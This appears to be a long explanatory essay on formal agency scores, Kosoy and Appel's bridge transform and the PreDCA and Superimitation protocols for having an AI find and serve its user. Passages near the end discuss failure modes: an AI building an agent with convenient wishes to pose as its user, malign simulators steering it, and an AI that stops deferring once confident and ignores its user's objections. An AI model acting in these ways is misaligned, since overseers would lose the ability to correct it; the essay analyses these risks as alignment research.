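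Legg and Veness also made small changes to the reference machine. They used 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of 5, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, and gave the programs more computing time. None of these changes made a qualitative difference to the results. This is reassuring about minor details, but every variant was still BF, so we can't tell from this test what would happen on a very different machine, such as the one Hibbard built to favour chess. Legg and Veness acknowledge that BF is only one data point, but are somewhat encouraged that it was the first machine they tried.

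The sample included nontrivial environments. A substantial share of the programs had 20 symbols or more, and by 30 symbols Legg and Veness couldn't understand many of them. The test could also detect improvements within a single agent. MC-AIXI's score rose steadily as it simulated more possible futures before each action. Basing its predictions on a longer stretch of history seemed to help only up to a point, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

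## How is a subprocess picked out of a world model before it is scored?

In the experiments where language models stacked blocks, the researchers knew which part of the system was the agent because they had connected it to the blocks. A world program has only a state and a rule for updating it, with no record of which part is an agent or how that part connects to the rest. To calculate a random-policy score, we need to know which facts in that state are the candidate's observations, which are its actions, and what would happen if it acted differently.

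Altair met this problem in 2012, in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*. A commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise, such as random signals on the network cable that connects an AI to the world. Altair answered that forest fires, natural selection and car factories have no clear boundaries or output channels to randomize. The commenter replied that the range of outputs is simply part of how one defines an optimizer. If we think of natural selection as producing genomes, for instance, we can compare an evolved genome with a random strand of DNA. This works when someone already has an optimizer in mind, but it doesn't help anyone find one. (The commenter couldn't fit forest fires into the scheme and took that as a sign that it isn't useful to treat them as optimizers. Altair thinks they clearly are optimizers, since they consistently turn forests into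 burnt forests.)

### Which programs is the world running?

Kosoy and Appel start from programs instead of regions of space. A program has its own inputs and outputs, so if we know that the world runs a particular program, we also know what that candidate observes and does. We still have to determine which programs a world runs.

Kosoy explains to Filan that a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Her example is a person who may be about to see a red room. We take the program that computes this person's choices, give it a red room as input, and let its output be which hand to lift. If the physical world would be the same whichever hand the program chose, we can't be sure that the program is running with that input. If the two worlds would look completely different, the program is running with that input, so the person sees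 a red room. Kosoy has also proposed a related test for finding the people who created an AI.

The test only works if whoever applies it is uncertain about the program's output. Someone who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 considers no world in which it equals 5, so the universe would always seem to them to be running "2 + 2". Kosoy and Appel avoid this by representing beliefs as sets of probability distributions, because a set can cover every output without fixing how likely each one is.

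The *bridge transform* turns the test into a calculation. It starts with a hypothesis that links what each program would output to what the physical world is like. We can picture these outputs as a table with one answer per program. For each possible physical history, the transform adds the set of tables that the history leaves open. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every open table gives 63, something in the world has done the multiplication. If one open table gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed the question into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. A set of open tables is permissible only if we can replace the true table with any other table in the set, keep the physics the same, and get a combination that the hypothesis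 still allows.

### A lamp and a program

In the simplest case, there is one program with two possible outputs, and the only physical fact is whether a lamp is on.

| Program's output | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

The *total variation distance* between the two rows is half the sum of their absolute differences, or (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5. The rows overlap by the remaining 0.5, because whatever the program outputs, the lamp is on at least 30% of the time and off at least 20% of the time.

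Both rows therefore fit an explanation in which, half the time, the lamp doesn't depend on the program and is on with a probability of 60%. The other half of the time, it is on if the output is 0 and off if the output is 1. This gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80% for an output of 0, and 0.5 × 60% = 30% for an output of 1. No explanation can make the lamp depend on the program less often than this, so the hypothesis allows a probability of at most 0.5 that the program isn't running. This limit would be 1 if the rows were identical and 0 if they didn't overlap at all, in which case the program would certainly be running.

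We can apply the same test to the room with ten signals. The world is running the follower if the heater would behave differently if the follower's answers were different. If we then install a backup thermostat that overrides the follower, the heater no longer depends on the follower's answers, but the voltage in its wire still does. By this test, the world is then running the follower only if our description of the world includes the wire.

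The candidates are programs rather than places, so the number of copies doesn't matter. Two identical thermostats that receive identical signals would be one candidate. Kosoy argues that the number of copies isn't even well defined. Two servers in different rooms may seem to run two copies of an AI, but it is unclear how many copies a single computer runs if it calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or if it just has thicker wires.

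Kosoy and Appel also consider whether it is an objective fact that a program is running. If a hypothesis already includes a program's answer, the transform counts that answer as physically present. They suggest that this may be harmless for an agent inside the world, because once the agent has learned the answer, its memory contains it, and its memory is part of the world. I don't think this defence helps someone who scores a simulation from outside, because what that person knows isn't stored in the simulated world. That person has to be careful not to include the programs' outputs in the hypothesis.

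### Why it is hard to show that a program is absent

The lamp example gives an upper limit on the probability that the program isn't running, but no lower limit. The program might be running all the time, with a noisy connection to the lamp that produces the same percentages. In general, if the transform allows a case where some programs run, it also allows cases where more of them run. This property, called *downward closure*, means that the transform can never be used to show that a program isn't running.

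Kosoy and Appel accept the limit because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on other programs. For example, a description that mentions only the heater can't exclude a disconnected thermostat inside the wall. They also want a more detailed description to only narrow the possibilities, which conflicts with declaring programs absent.

Downward closure also restricts which goals the theory can attribute to a candidate. Suppose someone can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room, and would rather experience nothing than the red room. The transform always leaves open the possibility that the red-room experience is happening somewhere, so an agent that judges by the worst case must treat "nothing" as at least as bad as "red room". More generally, running more programs can never make things worse, so the destruction of the universe is always the worst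 outcome. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. It is a serious problem for a method meant to infer what people want.

Ogren, who credits Kosoy with the mathematics, presents a revised transform without this restriction, called the "conservative" bridge transform. It starts from the cases in which as few programs run as the hypothesis allows, and adds only what is needed to keep the result consistent. We can therefore use it to conclude that a program isn't running. In the lamp example, by my calculation, the probability that the program isn't running is now exactly 0.5, where before it could be anything up to 0.5.

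The drawback is that learning more can now add possibilities. Ogren gives an example with two tables of program outputs and only one possible physical state. If we know nothing about which table is correct, the conservative transform rules out any connection between physics and computation. If we then learn that the first table is correct, the transform implies that the world contains this fact, which it had previously ruled out. The original transform is more cautious and allows every combination from the start.

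The revision seems worthwhile when searching for agents, because without it every program remains a possible candidate. But "not running" should then mean only that nothing in our description of the world depends on the program. Ogren lists two further tasks, which are to connect the theory with results about learning and to find a set of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. The second would help show whether either definition is the right one.

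### An agent as part of the world's memory

Orseau and Ring get rid of inputs and outputs altogether. They first put the agent's code in the environment's memory, where the environment can change it. At each step, the agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines what the next version actually is. Then they let the environment do the agent's computing too. This leaves only a sequence of memory contents, whose value is

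V(past) = Σ ρ(m | past) × [w × u(past, m) + V(past, m)]

The sum runs over every possible next content m of the agent's memory. ρ is the probability that the environment produces m, u is the utility of the sequence so far, and w is the weight given to that time step. The best agent is the initial content with the highest value, subject to a limit on its length. The limit represents how many bits programmers are prepared to write and applies only to the initial content.

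One example uses the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. The agent starts as a square of cells, part of which is a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square may need to detect them and react.

We could turn this into a random-policy score by filling the square at random. If one filling in 1,024 keeps the heart alive at least as long as the candidate does, the candidate scores 10 bits. We don't have to say which cells are sensors and which are muscles. The agent can also die, which a permanent border between agent and environment rules out.

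But someone still has to choose the square and the heart, and the border is definite only at the first step. Orseau and Ring say it "may quickly blur or disappear" once the agent and the environment interact. The agent can drift away from its original cells, and the utility function can even depend on the whole grid. They leave open whether the agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or the weights given to different time steps. Kosoy tells Filan that their solution had problems, which she doesn't specify, and that it wasn't widely adopted.

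### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) looks for agents by experiment and defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

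The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, compared with 30% if it tries to go left. If the cheese is instead on the left 90% of the time, these percentages swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left.

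To formalize this, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a partner that describes how the variable is determined. The partner of the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the partner of its position is the chance of slipping. They then change one partner at a time and see whether any others change. The mouse has to be able to learn about each change, for example because the change lasts for many trials. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, wouldn't test whether its decision rule adapts. From the results, one algorithm draws a graph of which variables and partners influence which, and a second identifies the decision variables and the objectives they serve.

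This method suits a world program because we can rerun the simulation with different settings. It also deals with two problems that Kenton and colleagues find in Orseau, McGill and Legg's comparison of agents with devices. The first is that a single yes-or-no decision is too short to compress. The second is that a test based only on what a system actually does can classify a rock as an agent if the rock does well by luck. The first problem also affects the random-policy score, since a single yes-or-no decision can't score more than 1 bit under a uniform baseline.

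However, the method needs a list of variables and a way to measure and change each one. It can identify the mouse's choice as a decision only after someone has divided the world into the choice, the position and the cheese.

The results also depend on how much of a system's history we include. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes.

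The random-policy score also changes with this boundary. Suppose the heater in the room is equally likely to have normal or reversed wiring, and Comfort counts how often the heater does the right thing. A thermostat that can't detect the wiring has an expected Comfort of 5 whatever it does, so it scores 0 bits. If the candidate also includes a designer who checks the wiring before building the thermostat, its policy specifies ten answers for each kind of wiring, which makes 2²⁰ possible behaviours. The candidate scores 20 bits if the designer always builds the right thermostat, because no other behaviour does as well.

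A later paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), shows that adaptation can also reveal what an agent has learned about the world. In one simulation, a doctor treats patients whose diseases the researchers can't observe directly. The researchers simulate changes in who has which disease and record how the doctor's treatment policy adapts. From these records alone, they can estimate how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other. They recover the causal structure with high accuracy even when the doctor sometimes makes fairly serious mistakes. Experiments like this might help with scores that need a prior ζ by letting us measure a candidate's beliefs instead of assuming them.

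### Damage to the nerves or to the brain

The commenter who proposed random outputs wanted to separate intelligence from physical power. For a person, the outputs would be the signals the brain sends down the spinal cord. Someone with damaged nerves wouldn't count as less intelligent for failing to raise an arm, because no signal from the brain would raise it. Another commenter objected that the same paralysis would lower the score if the damage were in the brain.

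To see how large the effect is, suppose someone operates the heater by hand and knows the right answer to all ten signals. After the fifth signal, an injury leaves the heater off for the rest of the run. The heater's settings over the whole run are 0110100000, which are right for eight of the ten signals. The table gives the person's score on Comfort under a uniform baseline.

| Injury | Outputs are the brain's signals | Outputs are the heater's settings |
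|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| In the nerves | 5 | 4.19 |
| In the brain | 4.19 | 4.19 |

If the injury is in the nerves, only the brain's first five signals make any difference, and all five are right. One random policy in 32 does as well, so the person scores 5 bits, the highest score available. If the injury is in the brain, the alternatives include sending the right signals for all ten answers, which is much better than the person does. If we draw the boundary at the heater, the location of the injury doesn't matter.

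The first commenter defended the difference by pointing out that being in a prison cell limits a man's freedom without making him less intelligent. I agree that the brain's signals are the better boundary for measuring how well someone chooses. But the score still falls from 10 bits to 5 after the nerve injury, so it doesn't completely separate intelligence from power. After total paralysis, the score would be 0 on any goal outside the person's head.

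### A clerk, her calculator and the firm

Boundaries can also be nested. Suppose a clerk has to work out 37 × 24, which is 888, and could write down any whole number from 0 to 1,023. Working in her head, she gets within 15 of the answer. Of the 1,024 numbers she could write, 31 are at least that close, so she scores 5.0 bits under a uniform baseline.

With a calculator, she gets exactly 888. If we treat the clerk and the calculator as a single candidate, it scores 10 bits. If we treat the calculator as part of her environment, her actions are keypresses. Six presses on a keypad with 16 keys allow 2²⁴ sequences, and if 64 of these leave 888 on the display, she scores 18 bits. The smaller candidate scores higher, although nothing physical has changed. As with the heater that had two switches, the score depends on what we count as one action, so we can't find the right boundary just by looking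 for the highest score.

The clerk's firm is a candidate too, and it might pass the test in *Discovering Agents* only because one manager does. If the manager chooses the best of 1,024 possible prices, both she and the firm score 10 bits on profit. Adding the scores would count her decision twice. To find out whether the firm adapts without her, we could replace her with someone who never changes the price and see whether other employees correct it.

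The bridge transform doesn't single out one of these candidates either, because the clerk, the clerk with her calculator, and the firm correspond to different programs, and the world can run all of them at once. The transform does relate some of these programs to each other. In the revised theory, if one program runs exactly when another gives a certain answer, the second must also be running, at least in part. So if the firm runs its reordering program exactly when the clerk's total is 888, the world must also be running whatever produces the total.

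### Behaviour, source code and the agent's computer

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) looks for agents by checking whether we can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs about a POMDP and its behaviour as a solution. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of choosing actions without seeing the true state of the world. The method ignores how the machine came about, so it could count a finished thermostat as an agent without its designers. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation, in which its internal states seem to influence a hidden world. The random-policy score would give that machine 0 bits on any goal outside itself.

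Kosoy's position is somewhere in between. Her earlier measure of goal-directed intelligence is purely behavioural and depends only on the policy. The physicalist score also depends on the agent's source code, but she thinks this difference might be minor because the code mainly serves to locate the agent in the universe.

A more important difference comes from the computer the agent uses, which Kosoy calls the "envelope". In the physicalist theory, an agent can run programs on it and read the results. The agent's policy covers these steps as well as its actions in the outside world, so Kosoy suggests that the policy in a sense reflects the agent's conscious thoughts. Two chess players who make identical moves can therefore have different policies if only one uses the computer to examine positions.

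To identify such an agent, we must find its source code running and also check that any calculation it seems to have done on the computer physically happened. Suppose the clerk types 37 × 24 into a broken calculator whose display is stuck at 888. She writes down the right answer, but there may be nothing in the world that depends on the product of 37 and 24. If nothing does, Kosoy's condition rules out describing her as someone who used a calculator to multiply.

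Kosoy doubts that this condition is strong enough, because it doesn't require the calculation to cause what the agent sees. If someone in the next room happened to multiply 37 by 24, the condition would hold even though the calculator is broken. She also suggests the score may need a penalty for complicated rules connecting the agent's actions to the programs it supposedly runs. Without one, we could describe almost any coincidence as the use of a computer.

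Someone also has to decide where the source code ends and the computer begins. A chess program's search through positions is part of its policy if we describe the machine as a small program that uses a computer to search, but not if we describe the search as happening within the program's own code. The penalty on connecting rules might favour one of these descriptions, but Kosoy has only proposed the penalty as a possibility and hasn't said how large it should be.

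## Can the scores single out the right agent among many candidates?

In 2022 Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) as a way for an AI to work out which agent it should serve. Pointing the AI at a particular person is hard. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that if we attach sensors to a person's muscles and connect them to the AI, the AI might learn to refer to the sensors instead of the muscles. Under PreDCA, the AI considers many hypotheses about the universe, searches each one for agents, and narrows those agents down to a user.

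Suppose an engineer switches on a new AI while her cat sits beside the monitor. Her firm used an older AI to write some of the new AI's code. The candidates include the engineer, her cat, her late grandmother, her firm, the older AI and any AI that the new one might build later.

### Who could have prevented the AI?

The bridge transform lists the programs that run in a hypothetical universe, and the agency score identifies the agents among them. A *precursor* is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by following a different policy. The engineer is a precursor because she could have left the switch off. The cat could have chewed through the power cable, the firm could have cancelled the project, the older AI could have written useless code, and the grandmother could have had no children. Even distant aliens are precursors if they could have invaded Earth long ago.

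An AI that the new AI builds later is not a precursor, because it exists only if the new AI acts in a certain way. Kosoy needs this exclusion because the new AI could otherwise build an agent with convenient wishes and make it the nominal user.

The score matters here because many things that aren't agents could also have stopped the AI. For example, a thermostat in the server room could have let the machines overheat. A threshold on the score would remove the thermostat, but probably none of the other candidates.

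The test would miss the engineer who created the AI when a hypothesis already implies that she pressed the switch. To test whether she is a precursor, we have to suppose that she didn't press it, which contradicts the hypothesis and leaves nothing to reason from. This is like conditioning on an event with probability 0 in ordinary probability, which means dividing 0 by 0.

Kosoy gives reasons why this might not matter much. A hypothesis that settles the engineer's choice may need a longer description, and 20 extra bits would make it about a million times less probable under a simplicity prior. Her choice may also depend on how she expects the AI to behave, and Kosoy thinks the test works in that case.

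To fix this, Kosoy suggests also considering coarser versions of the hypothesis. One version might state that the AI runs only if the engineer presses the switch, without stating whether she does. If we then suppose that she doesn't, it follows that the AI never runs. Kosoy calls this a "soft counterfactual". To apply it systematically, she would take all the coarser versions in the simplicity prior, make the supposition in all of them together, and rescale the result. But the coarser versions have to leave out the right details. A version that also omits the connection between the switch and the AI no longer implies that the AI would have stayed off.

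Kosoy later sketched a definition of causality that she finds more elegant. It applies the bridge transform twice to find which programs affect whether others run. The second step can be done in two ways, and she wasn't sure which is correct.

### What a high score leaves open

Next, the AI classifies the precursors. It should classify humans as benign, and animals and earlier AIs as irrelevant. The malign class is for agents that might be simulating the AI's whole world to influence what it does. A hypothesis that the AI is in such a simulation can be simpler than the truth, so a simplicity prior may give it a lot of weight. Whoever runs the simulation is a precursor, since they could have chosen not to run it. The AI discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.

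Kosoy proposes using g and the agent's computational resources for this classification. A single value of g is not enough, because it doesn't indicate what kind of agent has it. An older AI could score above or below the engineer, and a well-run firm might score about the same.

Computing resources provide more information about the candidates. If the score includes a penalty for computation, it depends on the size of that penalty, so each agent has a curve instead of a single number. Two agents that each score 300 bits with no penalty could have very different scores with a large one. Kosoy would also consider how much computing power the agent has for its own calculations. These figures might distinguish a brain from a data centre, though nobody has measured them for either.

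She therefore adds a rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and whatever we know about other AIs. The score can rule out rocks and thermostats, but the AI seems to identify the right agent mainly through the model of humans, which someone has to give it.

Kosoy has also suggested that the filter for malign agents may be unnecessary. She conjectures that two agents come to compatible beliefs if they live in the same universe, can each see what the other sees, start from similar priors and don't treat their own location as special. Any simulation hypothesis that convinced the AI should then convince the user too, and the user would still be in the simulation. The argument could fail if the simulation contained only a crude copy of the user that the AI didn't recognize. The conjecture may also require the two agents to have similar utility functions. That would make the argument circular,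 since the protocol is supposed to give the AI the user's utility function.

### Picking the nearest agent

The classification would still leave as candidates every human who could have prevented the AI from existing, including the grandmother, and perhaps some of her prehuman ancestors. To find the user, Kosoy looks for an agent that can quickly affect the AI and be quickly affected by it.

We imagine that the AI takes a random action, then measure how many bits of information another agent's observations would give about that action. This quantity is called *mutual information*. Suppose the AI shows one of eight colours at random. The engineer can tell all eight apart, so her observations give 3 bits about the colour shown. If the cat can only distinguish two groups of four colours, its observations give 1 bit.

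The same test in the other direction shows whom the AI can observe. If the engineer reacts to the colour and a camera picks up her reaction one second later, the loop takes a second. A colleague who receives a screenshot by email might take an hour, and anyone four light-years away needs at least eight years. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor with the shortest loop. But the AI's camera can't record every signal in the engineer's brain, so Kosoy suggests fixing a short time limit and choosing the agent with the strongest connection within it.

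The table leaves out the score, since all six candidates would probably pass a low threshold.

| Candidate | Could have prevented the AI | Human | Short loop with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cat | Yes | No | Weak |
| Firm | Yes | No | Yes, through the engineer |
| Older AI | Yes | No | No |
| Grandmother | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI built later | No | No | Possibly |

Only the engineer passes all three tests. The firm is the hardest to exclude. If its observations include everything its employees see, they reveal at least as much about the colour as the engineer's do. Choosing the candidate with the strongest connection therefore can't favour her over the firm, so the model of humans has to rule the firm out. Kosoy also warns that someone could arrange a simulation so that a malign agent has the strongest connection.

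### Inferring the goal from the past

The last step is to find the utility function that best fits the user, which is the one that maximizes g − K(U). The AI uses only the user's behaviour from before the AI could influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. If there are several users, Kosoy would put their utility functions on a common scale and combine them.

An agent in this theory is a program, which specifies what the agent would do even in situations that haven't come up. Many programs fit the same past behavior but differ in what they would do in other situations. According to one summary of a talk Kosoy gave in 2022, the AI should choose the program with the highest g − K(U).

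This would make people look more competent than they are. Suppose the faulty follower has matched eight of ten signals, with ten more to come. One program that fits this record keeps making mistakes at the same rate and matches 16 of the 20, while another makes no further mistakes and matches 18. Under a uniform baseline, the first scores 7.4 bits on Comfort and the second 12.3, so the rule selects the flawless continuation. Similarly, it might select a grandmaster's program for someone who has played two sensible opening moves, which would imply that she cares a great deal about chess.

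*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests choosing between equivalent programs by description length. This seems better, because a program that plays flawless chess is usually longer than one that plays mediocre chess, at least if we count computation.

### When the threshold is wrong

The 2023 version of the protocol, called Physicalist Superimitation, no longer sorts precursors into classes. The AI starts running in a room with one person. It watches them through a camera, and they can read its output. In each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents and then the user. It discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one.

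The threshold on the agency score is now critical. Suppose the engineer scores 300 bits and the cat 60. With a threshold of 100, only the engineer counts as an agent. With a threshold of 50, the cat may count as a second user, and the AI then discards the hypothesis even if it is true. With a threshold of 400, the AI finds no user and also discards the hypothesis, so in either case only false hypotheses can remain.

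Kosoy warns that we would have to set the threshold correctly and make sure the room contains no other agents. Otherwise, we might fail to separate the right agent from another one, much as the teleporter in the film *The Fly* merges a scientist with a fly that got in with him.

The choice of reference machine makes this harder, because changing the machine can shift both scores and leave one of them on the wrong side of the threshold. The scores of 300 and 60 are invented, and nobody knows the real gap between a person and a cat.

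One person's head might also contain several agents, or a person's preferences might change over time. Kosoy answers that such agents may effectively behave as one, and that she would start with the simple model and extend it only if it proves inadequate. This is a reasonable way to do research, but because of the rule against multiple users, a mistake here would be serious.

### The cost of computing a score

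If a random policy does as well as the candidate with probability 2^(−g), we need about 2^g draws on average to find one that does. Matching a candidate with 10 bits takes about a thousand draws, and matching one with 40 bits takes about a trillion. At a million draws per second, 40 bits would take about 13 days and 60 bits about 36,500 years.

Checking whether g exceeds a threshold takes less computation than finding its exact value. If 3.1 million draws produce no policy as good as the candidate, we can be 95% confident that g is above 20 bits. This works for a low threshold, but each additional bit doubles the number of draws needed.

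Statisticians have faster ways to estimate small probabilities. One is to keep the better half of a sample of policies, make random changes to them, and repeat. Each round accounts for about one bit, so 40 bits might take 40 rounds of a thousand policies. This works only when some failing policies do better than others. For the safe with a 40-bit code, all wrong codes are equally bad, so there is no better half to keep.

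Each draw also requires calculating an expected utility. Kosoy points out in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that no program can compute this under ADAM's simplicity prior. The score in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* takes its prior as given, so it could be easier to compute, but calculating it requires knowing the candidate's source code. For the engineer, this would mean having something like a complete description of her brain and predicting what would happen if it followed each random policy instead.

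Estimating the complexity K(U) adds another error. We can find short descriptions of a goal, but we can't in general prove that there isn't a shorter one. If we miss a shorter one, we overestimate K(U), and our estimate of g − K(U) is too low. Under a simplicity baseline, we may also miss programs that take very long to run but do as well as the candidate, and then our estimate of g is too high. Since these errors have opposite signs, we can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

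Kosoy suggests replacing K with a measure that also counts computation, and restricting utility functions to those that a finite-state machine can define. Her main hope is that the AI won't have to calculate the scores one by one. The protocol only specifies what to optimize, and a practical algorithm might approximate the result. Some learning algorithms already come close to the best policy in small environments without tracking every hypothesis. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the details of such an algorithm are unknown and will have to wait for substantial progress on the theory. Nobody seems to have tried any of these approximations, even on a toy world with a few candidates.

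### Does the proposal still stand?

Kosoy listed three main concerns in 2022. The first was that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes. The second was the classifier, for which she had no concrete plan because it requires knowledge from outside computer science. The third was that the AI would stop deferring to its users once it was confident it had identified them correctly, except where deferring served their inferred utility function. She thought good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning might help with this.

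The third concern makes the first two more serious, because an AI that confidently picked the firm instead of the engineer would have no reason to listen when she objected.

Another alignment researcher, who summarized the protocol for a wider audience, listed what would have to be true for it to work:

- The theory of agency must give common-sense answers in messy real situations.
- The AI must fit the required architecture without losing much of its ability.
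- Serving the people alive today must leave room for moral progress, unless we would be happy to fix present values permanently.
- We need a good enough model of what a human is, or some other protection against malign simulators.
- The remaining mathematics has to work out.

A score could fail the first condition most easily, since even in the ten-signal room a constant output scored higher than a working thermostat under one baseline. This condition is also the easiest to test on a small scale.

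The same researcher worried that the process for updating hypotheses might favour a hypothesis that is slightly wrong about the human. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the correct hypothesis. She hopes for a theorem that rules out harmful hypotheses completely, but has not yet worked out its assumptions.

Kosoy has revised the proposal several times since then and now calls it Computational Superimitation. Around the end of 2024, she wrote that by far the biggest problem with the underlying theory, and so with the protocol, had been the principle that running more programs can never make things worse. She reported a proposed solution, the conservative bridge transform. She still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not. This would limit how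 sure the AI could be that the room contains no second agent.

It is also unclear which version of the score to apply to people. The physicalist version assumes an agent that gives its own viewpoint no special status, and Kosoy doubts that this describes humans. She has sketched an alternative in which the AI gives the user's viewpoint a special status. But this version takes the user's source code as given, so something would still have to find the user first.

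Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, guesses that some variant of the proposal could produce a provably aligned AI, given enough time and some assumptions about human psychology. He also expects better ideas, and thinks the proposal matters mainly as a proof of concept. Kosoy calls it "one candidate approach" in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, which sought money to hire a third researcher but raised none.

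In a later exchange, a critic said that very few people understand the proposal's assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped that Kosoy's group would not decide on its own that it had solved alignment. Kosoy answered that she hopes to build a superintelligent AI with this method or a descendant of it. First she wants a much more developed theory, assumptions checked against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and trials on scaled-down models. Even then, she would go ahead only if waiting for stronger evidence were infeasible because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.
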